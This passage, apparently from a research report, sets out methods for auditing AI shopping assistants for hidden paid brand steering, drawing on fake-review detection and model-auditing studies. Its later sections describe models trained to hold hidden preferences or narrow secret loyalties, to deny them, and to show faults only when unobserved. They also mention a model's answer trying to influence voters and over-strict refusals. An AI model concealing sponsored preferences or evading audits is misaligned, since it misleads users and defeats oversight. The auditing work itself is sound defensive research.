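Caveats about the other products are probably the most useful thing for an auditor to count. They had the strongest link to what people chose, and about 70% of the gap in caveats remained under the instruction to conceal. The gap in length fell by more than half, and the gap in flat descriptions nearly disappeared. A detector that checks only for praise of Brand H would miss an assistant that describes Brand H plainly and mentions a small fault in every other product.

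The experiment doesn't show how much product descriptions vary when an unsteered model writes them itself, so nobody can give a false positive rate for a test based on the LIWC gaps. These gaps were close to zero in the neutral chat, and Salvi and colleagues take this as confirmation that models describe products evenly unless someone asks them to persuade. But that condition used the catalogue's own descriptions. Since sponsorship was random, these would have come out about even whatever the model was inclined to write.

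A smaller weakness is that the three models that labelled the tactics could see which books were sponsored, despite instructions to ignore this. An auditor should hide that information from the scorers.

### Classifiers for advertisements inside answers

A more direct approach is to train a classifier on answers with and without advertisements. Touché, a series of research competitions, set this task in 2025. It used 30,731 answers from Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat, mostly to questions about commercial topics. The organisers had language models insert an advertisement into copies of 13,996 of these answers.

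The best results were F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00, which Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) reported in *JU-NLP at Touché*. F1 combines sensitivity and precision into one number, with a maximum of 1.

However, competitors trained and tested their classifiers on advertisements written in the same style, and an advertiser can change its style. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) trained seven classifiers on the competition data, then tested them on new advertisements for the same products in the same answers. The new advertisements were either overt or covert, and either emotional or rational. For example, an overt emotional advertisement for a holiday might promise memories to treasure, while a covert rational one might mention a low fare in passing. The researchers also used newer language models to write the new advertisements.

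The table gives results for five of the classifiers. The false positive rates follow from the published precision figures and the number of answers in the test set.

| Classifier | Sensitivity, original style | Sensitivity, covert rational style from newer models | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (simple) | 81% | 51% | 40% |
| Random forest (simple) | 91% | 43% | 5% |
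| MPNet, judging pairs of sentences | 93% | 59% | 0.3% |
| BERT, judging each word | 98% | 91% | 0.6% |
| ModernBERT, judging each word | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.2% |

The simple classifiers would run most easily on a customer's phone, but they did worst on the new style, at 51% and 43%. Covert advertisements were significantly harder to detect than overt ones in 26 of 28 comparisons, and those from newer models were significantly harder in 17 of 28. The classifiers that label each word did much better. They learn to mark which words belong to the product, the advertiser or the rest of the advertisement, so they have to locate the advertisement instead of classifying the answer as a whole.

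ModernBERT's result is impressive, and an auditor who suspects that an operator is pasting advertisements into finished answers should try a classifier like it. But the data may have the same problem as the hotel reviews. A second language model had edited every answer with an advertisement, while the answers without one were unedited, so a classifier could partly be detecting the second model's editing. An auditor could check this by having the same models insert a sentence that promotes nothing, such as a remark about the weather at the destination, and measuring how often the classifier flags it. Heineking and colleagues didn't include such a test.

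A steered assistant can also recommend a product without inserting an advertisement into an existing answer. If its system prompt includes an instruction to prefer Brand H, it can write the recommendation as part of the answer from the start, and the sentence "I'd choose Brand H" is the same whether or not somebody paid for it. So a classifier's high accuracy on inserted advertisements is weak evidence that it would catch a steered recommendation.

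### Scoring two descriptions

Suppose a customer tells the comparison site's assistant that she needs headphones for a loud train. Its suggestions include two pairs, from Brand H and Brand K, with the same price, customer rating, noise cancelling and battery life. Of the Brand H pair, the assistant says, "A superb pick for your commute. You said your train is loud, and the noise cancelling makes it all but disappear. The battery lasts 30 hours." Of the Brand K pair, it says, "Noise cancelling and a 30-hour battery, though some owners find it tight on longer journeys."

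The auditor can score the pair on a short sheet adapted from the tactics that Salvi and colleagues defined. Each check scores +1 if the wording favours Brand H, −1 if it favours Brand K, and 0 if it favours neither.

| Check | Brand H | Brand K | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlatives or emotional praise | Yes: "superb" | No | +1 |
| Link to what the customer said | Yes: "your train is loud" | No | +1 |
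| Caveat or warning | No | Yes: "though some owners" | +1 |
| Flat, minimal description | No | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+3** |
| Length, recorded separately | 26 words | 15 words | +11 words |

The zero for flat description is debatable, since Brand K's description reads rather like a list of features. The two human annotators in the book experiment agreed less about flat descriptions than about any other tactic. Under their codebook, annotators leave a tactic unmarked when in doubt, and the auditor should do the same. She should also note that nothing in the product data supports the remark about tightness, but she shouldn't add a second point for it, because that clause is already on the sheet as a caveat.

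A language model can do the scoring at scale if the auditor replaces the brand names with letters and checks a sample by hand. In the book experiment, the three models' joint labels included every caveat that both human annotators had marked in a sample of 75 descriptions, but about a quarter of the caveats the models marked had not been marked by both annotators. Such errors add noise, but they shouldn't favour one brand if the scorer can't identify the brands.

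One score of +3 means very little, because the assistant might have written the same thing about Brand K on the next attempt. The auditor needs the same name swaps and rotations as before. If the warm description stays with the name "Brand H" after the swap, the name is affecting the wording.

She then has to repeat this with the reference. Suppose that over many requests the assistant attaches a caveat to Brand K in 40% of answers and to Brand H in 10%, while the reference does so in 25% and 15%. The gap is 30 points in the assistant and 10 in the reference, so the comparison leaves 20 points unexplained.

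Finally, she should split the answers by which product the assistant recommended. If the losing brand gets as many caveats when it is Brand H as when it is Brand K, the caveats are probably just part of how this assistant explains a choice. If Brand H rarely gets caveats even when it loses, the assistant is favoring Brand H in a way that an ordinary recommendation wouldn't explain.

This procedure is a proposal. Salvi and colleagues tested the tactics on models with known instructions, but nobody has measured how often a score like this one detects a steered assistant or wrongly flags an unsteered one.

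### When the auditor doesn't know which product is sponsored

In the headphone case, the auditor suspected Brand H from the start. If she had no suspect, the warmest description alone would not show which product was sponsored, because one product in every answer will have the warmest description. If an unsteered assistant describes five equally good headphones and their scores vary purely by chance, the highest will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Treating the highest score as suspicious would therefore make nearly every assistant look steered.

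Testing many requests helps if the favoured brand stays the same. Over 74 different requests, chance variation in one brand's average score shrinks to about 0.12 standard deviations. A brand that averages half a standard deviation above the others is then very unlikely to have scored that high by chance, even after correcting for testing 40 brands. The auditor still has to compare it with the reference and test it again on new requests, as with any brand flagged in a scan.

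Averaging would fail if the sponsor kept changing, as it might if each question were auctioned separately. In the book experiment, any title could be sponsored in one conversation and not in the next, so a search for a consistently favoured book would probably have found nothing, even though the assistant was steering most of its readers.

In that case, the auditor could measure how unevenly the assistant treats the products within each answer, without identifying which one it favours. If one description in five is 67 words longer than the rest, lengths vary more than they would in an even-handed answer. She would calculate the spread of lengths or scores in each answer, then compare the average with the reference's on the same requests. A wider spread would show that the assistant treats the products less evenly than the reference does, but not that anyone had paid, because a system prompt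 such as "be decisive" could have the same effect. With concealment, the difference in length falls to 29 words, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

None of these scores covers products that the assistant leaves out. If it answers the question about the loud train by naming only Brand H, there is no description of Brand K to compare with Brand H's, even if the sponsor paid to have Brand K left out.

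## Checking patterns across many answers

Fake reviewers can learn to write like customers, but behaving like customers is harder. They have to produce many reviews quickly, for products they didn't choose, with ratings that someone else sets. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, measured how well this behaviour reveals fake reviews. Using 64,195 Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants in Chicago, they trained classifiers to predict which ones Yelp's filter had hidden as suspicious, about 14% of the total.

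| Evidence | Accuracy, hotels | Accuracy, restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (single words and word pairs) | 64% | 68% |
| Behaviour of the reviewer | 83% | 83% |
| Both | 85% | 86% |

These figures come from even mixes of hidden and visible reviews. For hotels, the published precision and sensitivity imply that the wording classifier flagged 80% of the hidden reviews but also about 51% of the visible ones. The behavioural classifier flagged 85% of the hidden reviews and 19% of the visible ones. On the natural mix, about 43% of the behavioural classifier's flags would be right, compared with 20% of the wording classifier's.

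The behavioural classifier needed only five measurements of each reviewer.

| Measurement | Authors of hidden reviews | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviews in one day | 75% wrote six or more | 90% wrote three or fewer |
| Share of ratings with four or five stars | Above 80% for 85% of them | Varies widely |
| Average length | Mostly under 135 words | Over 200 words for 92% |
| Distance from other ratings of the same business | At least 2.5 stars for 80% | Mostly within 0.6 stars |
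| Highest similarity between two of their own reviews (0 to 1) | Above 0.3 for 70% | Below 0.18 for 70% |

Bursts occur because a seller who pays for forty reviews of an obscure kettle usually wants them soon, while real customers arrive gradually. Ratings deviate from the consensus because a paid reviewer gives five stars to a hotel that other guests give two. Near-duplicate reviews appear because reusing text saves the reviewer work. At the product level, bought five-star ratings distort the distribution, so the kettle has far more fives than similar kettles do. Honest reviewers can produce all of these patterns too. For instance, a television appearance can cause a burst, and a guest who is hard to please can rate a hotel well below the consensus.

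The signals also overlap. Removing the deviation signal from the combined classifier lowered accuracy by less than one point, while removing length or the share of positive ratings lowered it by about four to five points.

All of these results measure agreement with Yelp's filter, whose workings are secret. If the filter flags accounts that post six reviews a day, a classifier that uses the same measure will agree with it without being any better at finding fakes. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that Yelp does filter on behaviour. They also take the strong link between odd behaviour and hidden reviews as evidence that Yelp's labels are mostly right, but a filter that hid honest reviews by people with odd habits would produce the same link.

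### Why wording worked on commissioned fakes

The same wording method was 89% accurate on the hotel reviews that Ott and colleagues had paid people to write. To explain the gap, Mukherjee and colleagues compared how often each word occurs in fake and genuine reviews, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(F \,\|\, N) = \sum_w F(w)\,\log_2\frac{F(w)}{N(w)}$$

*F*(*w*) is the frequency of the word *w* in fake reviews, and *N*(*w*) is its frequency in genuine ones. The sum is large when fake reviews often use words that genuine reviews seldom use. Swapping *F* and *N* gives a sum that is large when genuine reviews often use words that are rare in fake ones.

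| Reviews | Words that fakes overuse | Words that fakes underuse |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned hotel reviews | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Yelp hotel reviews | 2.23 | 0.39 |

The commissioned fakes differed from genuine reviews in word use about equally in both directions, which gave a classifier many words for telling them apart. The Yelp fakes mostly used the vocabulary of honest guests but overused a few words, such as "us", "price", "feel" and "comfort". In the Yelp set, 200 words accounted for 75% of the difference between the two directions, compared with 20% in the commissioned set. A single fake review may contain few of those words, so it is hard to detect on its own.

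A classifier trained on commissioned fake reviews was only 53–55% accurate on Yelp reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the workers who wrote the fakes, for a dollar each, knew little about the hotels and had little reason to try hard, unlike people with a stake in the business. Mistakes by Yelp's filter could also explain part of the low accuracy, since an honest review hidden by mistake still reads like one.

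### Products that share reviewers

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, avoided the problem of uncertain labels by watching sellers buy reviews. They sampled about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were asking for five-star reviews in private Facebook groups, and compared them with 2,714 competing products.

They then built a network that links two products if at least one person has reviewed both. An ordinary kettle's reviewers are a few of Amazon's millions of customers and have little else in common. A seller who buys reviews has to use the much smaller pool of people who sell them, and those people also review the other products in the scheme. The most useful measurement was the clustering coefficient. Suppose a kettle shares reviewers with a lamp, a phone case and a dog bed. If two of the three pairs among those three products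 also share reviewers, the kettle's coefficient is 2/3.

| Evidence | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 75% | 14% |
| Review text | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| All of it | 83% | 12% |

Shared reviewers were only slightly better evidence than metadata. Their main advantage is that they are hard for sellers to disguise, whereas sellers can easily ask for reviews at a slower pace or in different words. Some of the false positives may also be competing products whose sellers bought reviews elsewhere. Even so, if one product in twenty had bought reviews, only about 27% of the products flagged by the full classifier would have them.

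A platform may not need known cases to use the network. He and colleagues sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters without labeling any as suspicious beforehand. Two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of those their trained classifier flagged. This check is partly circular, because both the classifier and the clustering used the network measurements.

Outsiders can do something similar with public data. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products they had also seen in Facebook recruitment groups. This is impressive because these campaigns recruit real customers who buy the product, so each review looks authentic. The other 13 bursts could be innocent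 or could come from unmonitored groups. The 92.2% is a sensitivity, so it doesn't measure how many honest reviewers the method would wrongly flag.

### Translating the signals to a model

Each of these signals has a rough counterpart in an assistant's answers.

| In reviews | In a model's answers |
|---|---|
| A burst of reviews | A brand's share jumps between two dates |
| Ratings far from the consensus | Recommendations far from the panel's |
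| A distorted rating distribution | A brand appears always or never, depending on the question |
| Near-duplicate text | The same phrase about one brand in unrelated requests |
| Products that share reviewers | Brands that gain together and share an owner or advertiser |

The tests below are proposals. Researchers have tried parts of them on models, but nobody has published their sensitivity and false positive rate for hidden commercial steering.

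### A jump in a brand's share

The auditor sends the same headphone requests to the assistant at regular intervals and compares Brand H's log-odds before and after a given date. A popular new product could raise Brand H's share in every model, so she subtracts the median change in the panel:

$$J = (\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})_{\text{suspect}} - \text{median}\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})_{\text{panel}}$$

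If the assistant's recommendations of Brand H rise from 10% to 20%, the log-odds rise by 0.81. If the panel's median rises by 0.10, *J* is 0.71, so Brand H's odds have doubled relative to the panel. To judge whether that is unusual, the auditor compares this *J* with those of other brands on that date and of Brand H in earlier periods.

Sampling alone seldom changes a brand's overall share much. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.998 between fifty brands' shares in one part of the answers and their shares in the rest. Such a correlation could still hide a change in one brand's share.

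The share of answers that name a brand can also stay stable for weeks. In *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, Żatuchin (2026) tracked 12 software brands in Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers for 52 days, asking each of 54 questions three times per round. When all three answers to a question named a brand, or none did, the same was true in the next round compared 94.5–97.5% of the time, and no brand went from all three answers to none or the reverse. ClickUp's share of answers about project management software fell from 69% to 59% in three weeks, but each round had only 54 such answers, so the drop is about five answers and could be chance.

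The most likely innocent cause of a real jump is an ordinary model update. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model kept the same name, but a year later its pattern of bias had changed significantly, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Successors of the other models also preferred those founders, but by different amounts. Presumably no university paid for these preferences or for the changes in them.

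The operator may also have switched to another model or changed how the assistant searches. Żatuchin used earlier Pro answers to forecast which brands later answers would name. The average squared error was 0.026 for new Pro answers, 0.079 for answers collected in the same hours from the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 0.056 for Pro when it was instructed to search the web. Adding a search tool without that instruction may change little. Pro had searched in only 1 of 540 earlier answers, and in Parikh's spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 recommended brands in 42 categories without searching once.

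The auditor should therefore check whether the model changed on the date of the jump. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words in one period with those in the next, using about 50 tokens (words or parts of words) per test. The paper suggested that undisclosed changes are pervasive. A shopping site won't normally show those probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output. It looks for inputs where two words are almost equally likely to come next, so that even a small change to the model can alter the answer.

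If the layout of the answers changes on the day Brand H jumps, the operator may have switched models. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) trained a classifier that used the first 800 characters of an answer to identify which of five systems wrote it, and was right 97.8% of the time. Formatting statistics alone, such as sentence length and the use of lists, were enough for 95.8% accuracy. However, the classifier recognised none of 120 Grok answers collected with a different script and different prompts, so a new system prompt could look like a new model.

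Finding an update makes an innocent explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out payment, because a developer who trained a commercial preference into the model would also release it in an update. No published study has tested whether looking for jumps can detect steering that began on a known date.

### Deviation from the panel

For models, the panel score replaces a reviewer's distance from the consensus rating. But one score for all headphone requests can miss steering that affects only a few of them. The auditor can also count the requests for which the assistant usually recommends Brand H and at least nine of ten panel models usually don't. If she finds 12 such requests and 11 mention travel, she can use new requests to test whether the assistant steers users toward Brand H when they mention travel.

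*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used a similar count for value judgements, counting each model's answers that disagreed strongly with those of at least 9 of 11 other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. Some of Grok's were clearly misaligned, including one that tried to influence voters, while some of Claude's were refusals based on unusually strict moral standards, so the count doesn't distinguish bias from caution. Nobody has published the same test with planted brand preferences.

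In shopping answers, a model may mention a brand more often for an innocent reason: it lists more brands overall. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Gemini 3 Flash named an average of 8.41 brands when asked about gifts, while GPT-5.2 named 0.94. Gemini would therefore mention almost any gift brand more often. But when the questions were about leading brands in industries such as finance and health technology, Gemini named fewer brands than GPT-5.2, 3.01 versus 3.91. How many brands a model names for one kind of request is thus a poor guide to how many it names for another. The auditor can reduce this problem by dividing Brand H's mentions by all brand mentions, separately for each kind of request.

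She should also check that the answers are complete. A limit on output length cut off 83.1% of Gemini's answers to the industry questions mid-sentence. Any brand Gemini would have named after the cutoff is missing from the count, so another model's mention of it could look like a deviation.

Disagreement about the leading brand is also normal. Across 224 of the industry questions, three systems had the same most-mentioned brand only 42.4% of the time.

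A brand's distribution across questions is even weaker evidence, because unsteered models seem to produce the same pattern that steering might. If a sponsor had paid for certain questions, the favoured brand might appear in nearly every answer to those and in almost none of the others. An auditor could count the questions for which it appears in more than 90% or fewer than 10% of answers. But in the first round of *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, 200 of 216 combinations of brand and question had the brand in all three answers or in none. A brand with a true rate of 50% would show this result by chance a quarter of the time, but that explains only a small part of the 200. No published test has used this pattern to look for steering.

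### Stock phrases about one brand

A paid reviewer who repeats herself is saving time, which a model has no need to do. But an instruction or a training reward could make an assistant describe Brand H with the same phrase whether the customer asks about a noisy office, a long flight or a gift for a teenager. The auditor looks for phrases of three to five words that recur in descriptions of Brand H across unrelated requests, and compares how often they occur with other brands:

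$$R = \frac{\text{share of Brand H descriptions with the phrase}}{\text{share of other descriptions with the phrase}}$$

Suppose "effortless all-day comfort" appears in 30% of the assistant's descriptions of Brand H and 2% of its descriptions of other headphones, so *R* is 15. In the reference, the figures are 10% and 2%, so *R* is 5. The assistant therefore ties the phrase to Brand H three times as strongly as the reference. She should count each request once, however often she repeats it. As with a brand found in a scan, she should test the phrase on requests that she didn't use to find it.

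The comparison with other brands is necessary because models often repeat themselves. *Antislop* (2025) measured which words 67 models overuse compared with people, and "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the models. Models also share longer phrases. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each answered open-ended questions 50 times, and the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average. One reason may be that models are trained on one another's text, which is how *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) explains the spread of "testament to" across companies' models.

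A phrase can also be tied to one brand for an innocent reason. The manufacturer's description may say "effortless all-day comfort", and shops and reviewers may have copied it. The auditor should search the web for the phrase. If it comes from the product page, the assistant may only be repeating that text, although the page could itself have been written to influence assistants.

Accidental rewards in training can also spread a phrase. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. A reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured such metaphors, and further training spread them to other modes.

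The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many per response as in all other responses. An auditor who tested only the default personality would have seen a much weaker effect. If the overused word had been a brand name, the same accident would have looked much like hidden promotion. No published study has tested whether brand-specific phrases can distinguish such accidents from hidden promotion.

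### Brands that gain together

A commercial deal may cover several products. If a conglomerate pays a shopping assistant to promote its headphones, kettles, razors and dog food, each product might gain too little to stand out on its own, but all four would gain together.

The auditor first calculates each brand's gain, which is its log-odds in the assistant minus its log-odds in the reference. She then groups the brands by owner, using company records, or by advertiser, using the labelled ads that the site shows beside its answers. The quantity to test is

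$$G = \text{average gain inside the group} - \text{average gain outside it}$$

To find out how often chance would produce such a gap, she shuffles the owners' names among the brands several thousand times and recalculates *G* after each shuffle.

A simpler version uses ranks. Suppose she has 40 brands and the conglomerate's four rank 1st, 3rd, 4th and 9th by gain, which adds up to 17. Of the 91,390 ways to choose four brands out of 40, only 38 have a total of 17 or less, so chance would produce this about once in 2,400 tries. If she tests 50 owners, the result would still be significant, with a Bonferroni-adjusted probability of about 0.02.

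The calculation assumes that without steering, any four brands would be equally likely to gain, which is often untrue. Parikh found that preference optimisation tends to raise brands that a base model is less likely to name, so if a company owns mostly specialist brands, they could all rise after an update without any payment. Large advertisers' brands could also gain without payment, because they are often famous and some models may favour famous brands more than the reference does. The auditor should therefore shuffle names only among brands of similar popularity and type.

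The nearest published test on models is the programming study by Catal and colleagues, who compared cloud companies' models with unaffiliated controls across 20 tasks such as storage, translation and messaging:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_s w_s\,(p_{\text{model},s} - p_{\text{controls},s})$$

Here *p* is the share of programs for task *s* that use the company's services, and *w* is the task's weight. Nobody had planted the biases found in the study, so it can't show how often the method would catch a real commercial arrangement.

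The study also shows why an auditor shouldn't treat every choice by an agent as separate evidence. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google for the first file of a project, Google's services also made up 90.3% of its choices in later files for unrelated tasks. Catal and colleagues therefore treated each project as one unit when they calculated uncertainty. An auditor should do the same with each shopping trip, because an agent that picks a camera may then pick the same maker's lens and bag.

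None of this reproduces the network of reviewers. If the assistant cites web pages, the auditor could approximate that network by linking two brands whenever the assistant cites the same page for both. A cluster of obscure brands that depend on the same few unknown websites might indicate planted content. Large review sites would link thousands of honest brands, so the auditor would need to give them little weight, just as a shared reviewer means less if that person has reviewed many products. This method is also untested for finding steered recommendations.

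### What changes without reviewer accounts

Sellers who buy fake reviews have trouble hiding the reviewers they share, because only so many real people are willing to post them. A language model's answers have no reviewer accounts, so an auditor can't look for this overlap. An operator can promote fifty brands by adding their names to a system prompt, without recruiting anyone, so the brands need not have anything visible in common.

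The auditor also loses independent sources of evidence. Forty customers who dislike a kettle each provide separate evidence, but forty answers from one assistant all reflect the same model and instructions. A panel restores only some of that independence.

The third loss is the historical record. Old reviews usually stay online with their dates, so Overgoor and colleagues could apply their method to a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023. An assistant's old answers are lost unless somebody saved them, and the model that produced them may no longer be available. Within about a year, providers had retired two of the four models that Facchini first audited in September 2025 and had withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. An auditor who wants to detect a jump has to start saving answers before it happens.

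An auditor has the advantage of controlling the questions. A burst of kettle reviews may only mean that more people bought kettles that week, but she can send the same requests before and after an update, so a change in customers can't explain a difference in the answers. She can also write unrelated requests to test for stock phrases.

An auditor can also plant a preference to test whether a method works. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) did this with a method for finding biases that affect a model's decisions, such as loan approvals, but don't appear in its stated reasoning. In a test on Gemma 3 27B, the system prompt contained a bias that the model was supposed to either keep secret or state openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly didn't flag any of the 40 open ones. This is the closest published test of finding a hidden preference across many answers, but it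 didn't involve brands. The 40 open cases were also biased, so they don't show how often the method would flag an unbiased model.

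## Searching for a trained preference when the product is unknown

The tests so far start from a suspected brand, or at least from a product category the auditor has thought to ask about. But a trained preference may appear on only one topic. A model could promote Fanta when asked about soft drinks and answer everything else like an unsteered model, so an auditor who tested only headphones, kettles and flights would miss it.

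A broad scan is cheap if the preference is strong. Suppose an unsteered model names Fanta in 5% of answers about soft drinks and the suspected model does so in 50%. Ten answers from each would usually be enough to mark soft drinks for a closer look. Scanning 500 categories this way takes 10,000 answers, or about $50 at half a cent each. But if the preference appears only for certain customers in certain countries, then with 20 types of customer and 30 countries there are 300,000 combinations to scan. That costs about $30,000, and the auditor still has to think of the right category.

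Lamerton and Roger encountered the same problem in politics in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. An auditor could in principle test every pairing of politician and condition. But each pairing might take 20 automated conversations, which Lamerton and Roger consider too expensive even for a moderately broad search.

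### Planting a preference to test the search

Researchers score search methods using planted-bias models. They train a preference into an ordinary model and check that the preference appears on the intended topic and not elsewhere. Then they give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the preference is.

A good test also includes a control, which gets similar training without the hidden behaviour. Otherwise a method may only be detecting that the model was trained. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models with hidden faults and paired each with a control. Each fault, such as leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody was reviewing the answers. When tested with ten known tricks for drawing out hidden behaviour, the faulty models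 and their controls showed the fault at indistinguishable rates.

High scores on models with planted preferences may not carry over to commercial models. Classifiers trained on commissioned hotel reviews did barely better than chance on Yelp reviews, and a preference planted in a short extra round of training may be just as different from one that a developer builds into a commercial model.

### What AuditBench found

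In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with planted biases, based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or subtle self-promotion. None of the 14 involves promoting an outside brand, so self-promotion is the closest to commercial steering.

The researchers used two ways to train each of the 14 behaviours into models. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had found the behaviour in the model. They then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

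The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspected model and add to its system prompt, and then it submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. Another model wrote up to 100 varied openings, the suspected model continued each one as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results.

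This score is generous because it allows ten guesses, and an auditor with one right guess would also have nine false leads to follow. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the percentages are sensitivities and don't measure how often the agent would flag a clean model. Self-promotion was one of the easier behaviours to find because it appeared in ordinary answers, and the agent reliably found it just by chatting with the model. A preference for one soft drink would come up much less often.

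Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents and were trained with the weaker method for preventing them from admitting it. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned it from conversations and were trained with the stronger method. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

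The plain-text tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will presumably produce similar text when given a suitable opening. A model trained on conversations learned the behaviour from examples, without any descriptions of it. A developer who wanted to sell soft drinks would probably train on examples or rewards rather than documents about the scheme, so the lower success rate on conversation-trained models may be the better guide.

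One tool, which makes the suspected model write the user's messages instead of its own, did work well on a conversation-trained model. That model had been trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which ordinary chat rarely revealed. With the tool, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. A model trained to promote Fanta might similarly invent users who ask about soft drinks, although AuditBench has no such model.

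Models with a planted bias can also contain accidental clues. In AuditBench's first version, about 11% of the training pairs for the stronger method mistakenly used a user's message as the target answer. Some models then kept writing after their own answers and added the user's reply. A detector could have learned to recognise that mistake instead of the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

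### Why asking the model is weak evidence

If an auditor asks a model whether it secretly favours a brand, a denial means little. AuditBench's document-trained models frequently admitted their behaviour before they were trained not to. Afterwards they admitted it far less often but still behaved the same way. Anyone hiding a commercial preference can add the same training. Most of the conversation-trained models didn't reliably admit their behaviour even before this training, perhaps because nothing they were trained on had described that behaviour.

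Lamerton and Roger gave auditors different amounts of information and counted how often direct questions revealed the loyalty in their four main models.

| What the auditor knew | Answers revealing the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that triggers the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 7–17% |

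Each model gave only 30 answers at each level, so the zeros don't rule out a low rate. Knowing the topic should help more with brands, because an auditor who suspects steering on soft drinks can ask for recommendations and count them, without needing the model to admit anything.

Admissions are unreliable too. One AuditBench tool changed the models' internal activations to make their answers more honest. The altered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour. The agent wasted time on these leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

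### Distill to Detect

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to think of the right question by making a hidden preference stronger until it appears in answers to other questions.

The method uses the probability that a model gives to each possible next word. Training a model to prefer Fanta slightly changes these probabilities everywhere. In an answer about gardening, the probability of "Fanta" might rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. The model would still almost never write the word, so reading its answers wouldn't reveal the change, but comparing the probabilities could.

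1. The auditor obtains the suspected model and the base version it came from.
2. She attaches a small add-on, called a cartridge, to the base. It consists of trainable values that affect the model much as a short text in front of every prompt would. The base's own parameters stay fixed.
3. She runs 5,000 ordinary instructions, chosen without any brand in mind, and adjusts the cartridge until the base's next-word probabilities are as close as possible to the suspected model's.
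4. She lets an auditing agent question the base with its cartridge in 30 separate sessions, and counts how many end with the same preference.

In the third step, the cartridge *α* is trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{suspect}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\alpha}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the set *D* of ordinary instructions, and *π*<sub>suspect</sub> and *π*<sub>α</sub> are the probabilities for what comes next from the suspected model and from the base model with its cartridge. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Mukherjee and colleagues used to compare the words in fake and genuine reviews. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The formula therefore selects the cartridge that makes the base model differ least from the suspected model, averaged over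 the prompts.

A perfect imitation would conceal the preference as well as the original does. The method works because the cartridge is too small for a perfect imitation. For each possible word *y*, Talaei and colleagues split the change from the base into two parts:

$$\log \pi_{\text{suspect}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \Delta_{\text{preference}} + \Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

(This leaves out a constant that doesn't affect the comparison between words.) The preference raises the probability of the same few words on every prompt, while the rest is spread over many small changes, some of which offset the preference on unrelated topics. Suppose the preference raises the log-probability of "Fanta" by 1.0 in answers about gardening and the rest lowers it by 0.9, leaving a net rise of 0.1. A cartridge that copies all of the preference but only a third of the rest produces a rise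 of 0.7, seven times as large.

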